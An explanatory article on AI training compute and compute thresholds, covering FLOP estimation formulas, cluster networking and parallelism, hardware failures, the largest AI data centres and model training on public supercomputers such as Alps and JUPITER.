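# High-performance computing, large AI training runs and compute thresholds

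## Training compute, computing capacity and the idea of a threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest models require more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), which no single chip could finish in a useful time. Developers therefore rely on high-performance computing (HPC), the use of supercomputers and clusters for jobs too large for ordinary machines. A cluster is many chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent machines from cloud companies, apply for time on public supercomputers or link several sites.

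A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect when the amount of computation exceeds a set number. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Other rules are based on the size of a cluster or the capacity that a cloud company makes available to a customer.

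### Work and speed

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

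The usual abbreviations don't reliably distinguish a total number of operations from a number of operations per second. Pinsent Masons uses "FLOPS" for the total in the AI Act, while the chip maker NVIDIA lists the speed of its products in "teraFLOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second. Readers have to tell from context which quantity is meant, and if they get it wrong, they can badly misread a law.

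President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set thresholds for both training compute and computing capacity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) says that companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A reader who mistook the first figure for a speed would conclude that the order applied to nobody, because NVIDIA's H100, a common chip for AI training, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, and reaching 10^26 per second would take some 100 billion of them. Mistaking the second figure for a total would make the order seem to cover anyone who ran a single H100 at full speed for more than about 28 hours.

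A computing capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s is the peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its peak, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A much smaller cluster would take longer to reach the same total, and an idle cluster of any size would never reach it.

### Two ways to estimate a total

Developers and outside researchers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them. They base the estimate on either the model's design or the machines used to train it.

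The estimate from design rests on a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training). *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

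The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models include the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 FLOP by the same formula. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the parameters active for each token.

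The estimate from hardware multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, L the length of the run in seconds and U the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. In another of the European Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

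Under the guidelines, providers may use either method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. Outside estimates are rarely that accurate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation, and even the estimates it labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports and belongs to a class where the margin of error is a factor of about 31. An outside estimate of 10^25 FLOP with a factor-of-three margin covers a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, so it cannot establish whether a model has crossed the European line, though the developer's own records can.

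### Numerical precision

A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format. A 64-bit number is stored as 64 binary digits and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Many scientific simulations need that accuracy because small errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise arithmetic, and developers commonly use 16-bit numbers and sometimes 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and take less time to fetch from memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second.

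The differences are large for the H100, which performs 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit matrix arithmetic, about 990 trillion in 16-bit and about 1,980 trillion in 8-bit. NVIDIA's specifications list 16-bit and 8-bit figures twice as high, with an asterisk meaning "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page on the chips in the university's own cluster, says to halve those values where sparsity does not apply, as in ordinary training.

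The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the chip time, if utilisation doesn't fall. The same switch doubles a cluster's rated speed, so about 50,000 H100s would be enough for 10^20 operations per second.

### A run in numbers

An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation delivers 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^14, useful FLOP each second. Over a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds), one chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,250 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500. The table shows how the number of chips changes when one assumption is changed.

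| Length of run | Format | Utilisation | H100s for 10^25 FLOP | H100s for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16-bit | 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 30% | 4,330 | 43,300 |
| 90 days | 8-bit | 40% | 1,620 | 16,200 |
| 30 days | 16-bit | 40% | 9,740 | 97,400 |
| 365 days | 16-bit | 40% | 800 | 8,000 |

Time has the largest effect on how many chips a training run needs. A developer with 800 chips can do as much arithmetic in a year as one with nearly 10,000 chips can do in a month, though few companies would want to wait that long for a model.

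Clusters use different chips, and expressing their capacity in H100-equivalents makes them easier to compare. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The older A100, which the Commission's guidelines rate at about 300 trillion FLOP/s, counts as roughly 0.3 H100-equivalents. The measure covers only peak speed, so a thousand H100-equivalents of old chips on a slow network may train a model far less efficiently than a thousand H100s in one hall.

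*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates training costs from chip time, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40% efficiency and a cost of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost about $70 million, and 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million. Both costs would double with 16-bit arithmetic.

### Which training counts

Training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a style of answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters according to a score for each attempt.

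*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which computation counts toward a model's training total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the AI Act uses a cumulative total that also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. According to the same article, the later stages use far less compute than pretraining. Where that is true, the definition makes little difference to the total. But if a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the definition may determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

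### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants to identify the most capable models before they are trained cannot test them, but can use training compute as a rough proxy for capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern called a scaling law, although practical abilities are less predictable. Developers can also calculate the total compute in advance from the size of the model and its training data. A compute threshold exempts most universities and small firms because they cannot afford large training runs.

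EU officials describe training compute only as an approximate measure of a model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A compute threshold selects models for closer examination, but other tests are needed to judge whether they are dangerous.

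Compute's correlation with ability would be of little use to governments if they could not observe or control compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that data, algorithms and skilled staff lack.

The compute used for large-scale training is detectable because it requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. They add that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is training there.

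Computing capacity is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Two users also cannot use the same processing time. By contrast, anyone can download and use a published algorithm.

Compute can also be measured, both as speed and as work. An inspector can measure hardware by counting chips and looking up their speed, and a developer can classify a model by adding up the FLOP used to train it. Sastry and colleagues observe that the two measurements serve different regulatory purposes but can support each other, because the size of a cluster limits what its owner could have trained on it in a given time.

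The last property is that the supply chain is concentrated. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and only a few companies handle the earlier steps. Governments can therefore intervene at a few points in the chain, as the United States has done with export controls.

### The argument from pooled computing

All of this seems to work best when a large training run happens in a large building. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveys technical means of monitoring and enforcing compute rules and finds that most of them assume centralised, identifiable data centres, an assumption he calls "increasingly fragile". He warns that if training across distant sites keeps growing, the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. He also cites Mueller, a sceptic who sees AI compute as simply distributed computing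 and argues that governing it would require control over all the world's networked machines. Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledge that decentralised training could make runs harder to detect.

Pressed into a few lines, the case against compute thresholds runs as follows:

1. A developer can pool computing capacity from anywhere.
2. A training run therefore has no fixed place.
3. A compute threshold works only on a run that has a fixed place.
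4. Compute thresholds therefore fail.

How freely a developer can pool computing capacity across data centres depends on engineering, because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results and distance slows the exchange. Even if pooling works well, a run spread across five data centres still takes place at five physical sites, each with an owner and an electricity meter.

Whether the location of the chips matters depends on the rule. The formula N × H × U × L does not include location, so the calculation is the same whether the chips are at one site or several. The European Commission tells providers with mixed hardware to average the peak speeds, and those whose number of chips changes during a run to calculate each period separately and add up the results. The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110, however, covered only machines in a single data centre, so an owner who spread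 the same chips over two sites could have fallen outside it.

"Fail" also has two meanings here: a rule may no longer apply to a run, or it may apply but the authorities have no way to learn that the run took place. Ansari is mainly concerned with detection. A developer who splits 10^25 FLOP among several sites still has a model above the European threshold, but an inspector looking for one very large cluster may never find the run.

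## What makes many chips one training machine

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results every few seconds, and in some arrangements every few milliseconds. Whether they can work as one machine depends on the network between them, so thousands of AI chips in one building don't necessarily form a cluster.

### Clusters and data centres

Common definitions of AI data centres and supercomputers don't specify how the chips are networked. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and run AI hardware. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and "may or may not be networked together". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer more narrowly, as a system on one continuous campus that can support large-scale training. In practice, the paper's criteria are the type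 of chip and the total peak speed, neither of which measures how well the chips can communicate.

The same chips perform very differently on different networks. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs*, a 2025 simulation study, compared identical servers of eight H100s joined by links of 3,000 or 80 gigabytes per second. As the simulated model and the number of chips grew together, the running time barely changed on the fast network, while the time lost to communication grew rapidly on the slow one.

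*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using this difference for arms control. Inspectors would limit the links between groups of chips to 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. By the paper's estimate, serving users across those links takes about 85 kilobytes per second, while training across them takes about 13,100. The groups could therefore keep answering users' questions, but joint training would be about a hundred times slower. The paper offers this limit only as a demonstration, since better training methods could get around it. Loading a large model would also take about 75 days under the limit, unless the operator could occasionally open a faster link.

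Avesani, Gu and colleagues note in *The Life of a Token* (2026) that technical reports on leading models often omit the network layout and how the developer divided the work. Meta is an exception. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s.

In Meta's network, eight chips share a server and communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection. Two servers fill a rack, and 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 chips, within which all chips can communicate at full speed. Eight pods in the same building make up a cluster of about 24,000 chips, but the links between pods can carry only about a seventh of the traffic that full speed would require. So even within one building, Meta's engineers had to plan which chips would exchange the most data.

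### One training step

Large training runs need many chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. One H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. It has only 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training has to store other values as well.

The developer therefore spreads each copy of the model over a group of chips and usually runs many copies at once. All copies start a training step with the same parameters. The step then goes as follows:

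1. Each group takes its share of a batch of text, runs the forward pass and compares the model's predictions with the actual text.
2. In the backward pass, the group calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would reduce the error.
3. The groups combine their gradients over the network, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce.
4. Every group applies the same update, so all copies match again.

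In the main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran 128 copies of the model, each on 128 chips. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 16.8 million tokens across the cluster. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, each step required 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta measured per chip, the cluster would take about six seconds to do this arithmetic.

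*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that in an all-reduce over many chips, each chip must receive about two numbers for every parameter it handles. Each of Meta's chips handled 1/128 of the model, so it had to receive about 6.3 billion numbers per step, or 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta's links of 400 gigabits per second could deliver that in about a quarter of a second. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, common in offices, would take about 100 seconds, and the chips would be idle for most of the run unless the developer used a method that exchanges less data.

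No group of chips can begin the next step until the combined gradient is ready, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. Meta found that one slow chip could hold back thousands of others. It also found that power use across the data centre could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or resumed together.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives different text to different copies of the model. Developers can also divide the model itself. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which have alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", within a layer. It places these experts on different chips.

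Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many numbers each form sends over the network in one step. In the table, n is the number of parts the developer divides the work into, P is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in the batch, k is the number of layers and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers).

| Form | What crosses the network | When | Numbers sent per step |
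|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 2P(n − 1) |
| Pipeline | Results of one group of layers | At each boundary between groups | 2bd(n − 1) |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications | 4kbd(n − 1) |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | In every layer that has experts | 2bd(k − 1)(n − 1)/n |

The formulas leave out some details of real models, but they show how the three kinds of parallelism compare in the amount of data they send. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a model of 180 billion parameters whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips. The model has a width of 12,288 and was trained on batches of about 4.2 million tokens. In each training step, pipeline parallelism sends about 0.7 trillion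 numbers, data parallelism sends about 23 trillion, and tensor parallelism sends about 1.4 trillion for each of the model's dozens of layers.

The timing of communication between chips matters as much as the volume. In tensor parallelism, a chip often can't continue until it has its neighbours' partial results, so it needs the fastest links with the shortest delays. Data parallelism can send gradients for one part of the model while the chips are still working on another. Meta therefore kept its 8-way tensor parallelism inside single servers, ran the pipeline across 16 groups of chips and used data parallelism for the longest connections. Newer hardware lets more chips share the fastest links, and NVIDIA now sells a rack in which NVLink connects 72 chips.

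Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle, because the later groups have nothing to do until the earlier ones pass on their results. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into m smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. In a simple schedule with n groups, the idle share is

(n − 1) / (n − 1 + m)

With 16 groups, the chips would be idle 94% of the time if there were a single piece, and 19% of the time if there were 64. More elaborate schedules reduce the idle time further and can in principle remove it, but they need more memory or communication.

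Expert parallelism falls between the other forms in its communication demands. Each token is sent to the chip that holds its expert, and the result must come back before the next layer can use it. The messages are fairly small if each token goes to one expert, but they occur in every layer, and an expert that receives too many tokens can overload its chip.

### Why extra chips bring less and less

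If a developer doubles the number of chips but keeps the batch the same, each chip does half as much arithmetic per step, while the number of gradients to exchange stays about the same, so communication takes a larger share of the time. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with an unchanged batch, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and the cluster did about 1.86 times as much work per second.

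The loss was small because Meta had tuned the system carefully. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80% efficiency at 4,096 chips for Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. Every exchange has a fixed delay, however little data it carries, so frequent small exchanges add up. The engineers recovered some of the time by combining small gradient messages into larger ones. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run whose throughput dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when a developer expanded it from 16 servers to 60. The team had to change how it divided the model to regain the speed.

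Other users can also slow a run by competing for the network. *TRANSIT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this competition affected up to about 36% of training jobs in production clusters and caused slowdowns above 30% in some settings.

A larger batch gives every chip more to do, but enlarging the batch is useful only up to a point. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction for the update, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough, further text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which a step with batch size b achieves 1 / (1 + B/b) of the greatest possible improvement, where B is the critical batch size. A batch of size B achieves half of the maximum, and a batch twice that size takes twice the arithmetic but achieves only two-thirds.

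### The data-movement limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find how far these effects allow training to grow. It searches for the fastest way to divide a given run over a given number of chips, accounting for memory speed, network speed and delay. They set the run length at three months and defined the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

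For H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit for dense models, 3 × 10^28, because the H100's arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network connections. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take about 6.5 million H100s. That run would be 2,000 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

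Beyond that point a developer can still train larger models by accepting lower utilisation. Delay is a harder barrier, because training steps have to happen in order and more chips would not help. Epoch AI's version of the calculation assumes a model with 120 layers, in which each step requires at least 480 matrix multiplications one after another. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so 90 days leave room for about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can process 7.2 × 10^15 tokens. Under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 360 trillion parameters, and 6 × P × D then gives 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP. The published figure is about 2 × 10^31.

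Both limits depend heavily on how quickly the useful batch size grows with the model. Epoch AI notes that a study by Zhang and colleagues, published just before the analysis, found faster growth than the simulator assumed. With that result, utilisation falls at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. An even more favourable assumption raises the figure to 3 × 10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Better hardware would help most if it both increased connection speed and reduced delays. Connecting all H100s at NVLink speed would raise the limit for dense models to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and also cutting every delay to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10^31.

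*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites both original figures unchanged. The figures come from a theoretical model of 2024 hardware in which chips never fail, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Failures and checkpoints

In a synchronised run, one chip's failure can stop all the others. To avoid starting over, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other values it needs to resume. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on a cluster of 480 chips. The team would replace the faulty server with one of four spares and restart the whole job from the latest checkpoint.

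Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Faulty chips accounted for 148, failures of the chips' main memory for 72, software bugs for 54, and network switches or cables for 35.

Later accounts sometimes confuse these categories. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that figure is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours, and those caused by hardware about every four hours.

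Each chip was fairly reliable on its own, averaging one unexpected interruption every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. If the program saved a checkpoint every 20 minutes, a failure would erase ten minutes of work on average, and restarting would take more time. Losing that much time is tolerable every three hours, but if it happened every 30 minutes, it would waste at least a third of the cluster's time. Larger clusters therefore need faster checkpoints, quicker restarts or ways to continue without the failed chip.

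Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and its staff had to intervene substantially only three times. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, over three months on 9,600 chips. This evidence suggests that failures make a large run more expensive but don't prevent it.

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and the all-reduce can spread the mistake to every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this cause and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

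### The largest clusters

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The peak speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year because owners installed more and faster chips. Each year, power needs doubled and hardware costs rose by a factor of 1.9.

In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine that had 27,648 chips and drew 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. Its peak speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s was twice the level at which Executive Order 14110 had required owners to report a cluster.

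Companies' share of the computing capacity in the dataset also rose, from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share may be even higher.

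The largest sites have since grown well beyond Colossus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026, counting only the power available to computing hardware:

| Site | Current power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
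| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

The order of the sites is uncertain because the first two differ by only 10%, while Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late May 2026, the record was about 760,000 H100-equivalents, at Meta's Prometheus site. If all of that capacity were used for one run at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine hours. In 90 days it would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 12% of the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for dense models on H100s.

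Few sites are likely to work as one training machine all the time. Epoch AI cautions that operators can divide a data centre among several users or run many jobs in it at once.

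## Public supercomputers, cloud rental and hybrid computing

A developer without a large cluster can apply for time on a public supercomputer or rent machines from a cloud company. If it has a small cluster, it can also add rented machines to it, which is called hybrid computing. The table compares the usual terms.

| | Public supercomputer | Cloud rental | Hybrid computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | A computing centre or funding body, after an application | The cloud company, by contract | The developer for its own machines, a cloud company for the rest |
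| For how long | A budget of chip-hours, spent in jobs of hours or days | By the hour, or for a reserved period | Always for its own machines, as needed for the others |
| Network | Fast, but other users share it | Fast in a reserved cluster, much slower between scattered machines | Fast within each part, usually slow between them |
| Price | Often free for approved research | A fee per chip-hour, sometimes with data-transfer fees | Cost of ownership plus rental |

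### Rank and training speed

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a high rank doesn't guarantee fast training.

According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine took first place in the list's 64-bit test in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It runs entirely on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and has no AI chips. On HPL-MxP, a related test that allows lower precision for much of the work, LineShine came fourth with 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American machine with AMD accelerators, came second in the 64-bit test but first on HPL-MxP, with 16.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. HPL-MxP gives a better idea than the 64-bit test of how a machine handles low-precision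 work, though it is not a training run.

Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, list both kinds of speed for four European machines:

| Machine | Country | 64-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | 16-bit peak (10^15 FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 1,000 | 23,300 | 23 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 435 | 10,644 | 24 |
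| LUMI | Finland | 380 | 4,562 | 12 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 241 | 4,313 | 18 |

LUMI is 58% faster than Leonardo in 64-bit arithmetic but only 6% faster in 16-bit. The choice of precision matters even more when comparing Lux with Alps. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, entered the list in 14th place in November 2026, with half the 64-bit score of Alps, which ranks tenth. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives Lux's 8-bit peak as 20 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice that in 16-bit, so Lux's 16-bit peak would be about 10 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly the same as that of Alps.

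Peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic can also mislead. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report switching most of the large matrix calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers partway through training the smaller of the two Swiss Apertus models, which has 8 billion parameters. Training speed rose by 26%, not the 100% that peak speeds would suggest. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error had grown noticeably, and they switched back.

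### Allocations, queues and time limits

A public computing centre gives each approved project an allocation, a budget of computing time. Some allocations are tiny. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription* (2026) describes a student project in Finland that received 100,000 free billing units on the Puhti supercomputer and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on a single A100.

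Training a language model from scratch takes far more computing. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 chip-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer over about three months. That is equivalent to running about 270 H100s continuously for that period, or roughly 5% of what Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s can provide in a year.

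Users with an allocation still have to submit their jobs to a queue. A scheduling program, most often Slurm, starts each job when enough servers are free. It usually gives lower priority to groups that have recently used a lot of computing time, and it fits small jobs into gaps between large ones. A job that needs a thousand servers may therefore wait much longer than one that needs ten.

The scheduler also ends each job at a set time limit, even if the model needs months more training. A long run therefore becomes a chain of jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint. If every 24-hour job waited 12 hours in the queue, the project would lose a third of its calendar time.

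The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates Alps, changed its rules to avoid such losses during the Apertus run. It set up a separate queue for large jobs, kept spare servers ready and raised the time limit to 48 hours. A 90-day run still needs at least 45 jobs under that limit. Each job queued the next one, and Slurm sent a warning a few minutes before the limit so the training program could save its work. The program also saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 chips.

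Sharing a machine causes other problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* reports that unrelated jobs slowed the shared storage system, which made the training speed fluctuate until the engineers moved the data to faster drives. The Apertus project also temporarily reduced other users' access to storage when it converted its text into tokens. When researchers checked large numbers of websites from the centre, internet providers received so many requests that they suspected an attack. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, every other project would have lost access to outside services.

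Where a job runs within the machine can also affect its efficiency. In tests on JUPITER, Raffi and colleagues found that a job with expert parallelism ran more efficiently within three groups of servers than spread across 17. Their program reproduces the communication of a training run but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses, so the tests show the effect of the network rather than the speed of a real run.

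### Models trained on public machines

Apertus is the largest of the public projects described here. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with CSCS and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines a CPU with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. CSCS can move servers between groups of users by changing software settings. It temporarily gave the project extra servers so that the team could meet the release date, help that an ordinary applicant would be unlikely to get.

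Earlier experiments had tested larger models without training them fully. The feasibility study *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) examined how to split models with up to a trillion parameters across Frontier, the American machine that now ranks third. A trillion-parameter model needs 24 terabytes of memory during training, about 300 times as much as one H100 has. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training it fully would have required 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

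Recent tests on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, follow the same pattern. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The model uses about 1 billion parameters for each token, so the run took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. They also began training a model with 220 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token, but stopped at 100 billion tokens. That run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter as much as the smaller model's.

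The Aurora team used the 220-billion-parameter model to test how well training scales. They increased the number of GPU tiles (the sections into which Intel divides its chips) from 384 to 12,288 and kept about 90% of the ideal speed. Aurora has 127,488 tiles, so the largest test used less than a tenth of the machine.

Other projects have used an even smaller share. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes models of microscopic brain images trained on JUPITER with 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total. No pretraining job used more than 256 of the machine's 23,536 chips. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that researchers at Lincoln Laboratory in the United States trained a 350-million-parameter model of computer code on 256 H100s. Some projects mainly adapt existing models. *EstLLM* (2026) improves a language model's Estonian, and its last two stages of training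 took only 266 chip-hours on LUMI.

Public machines also support research that companies have little reason to pay for. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a project to train a model on historical text, used Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs with British government funding.

A project can occasionally use nearly an entire machine. For *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), researchers had access to about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 servers while engineers were still completing the system. Such access makes large tests possible, but it isn't equivalent to three months of exclusive use.

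### How much computation Apertus needed

Apertus is a useful test of the two estimation formulas because the project published its design, its chip-hours and its training speed. The estimate from design is

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

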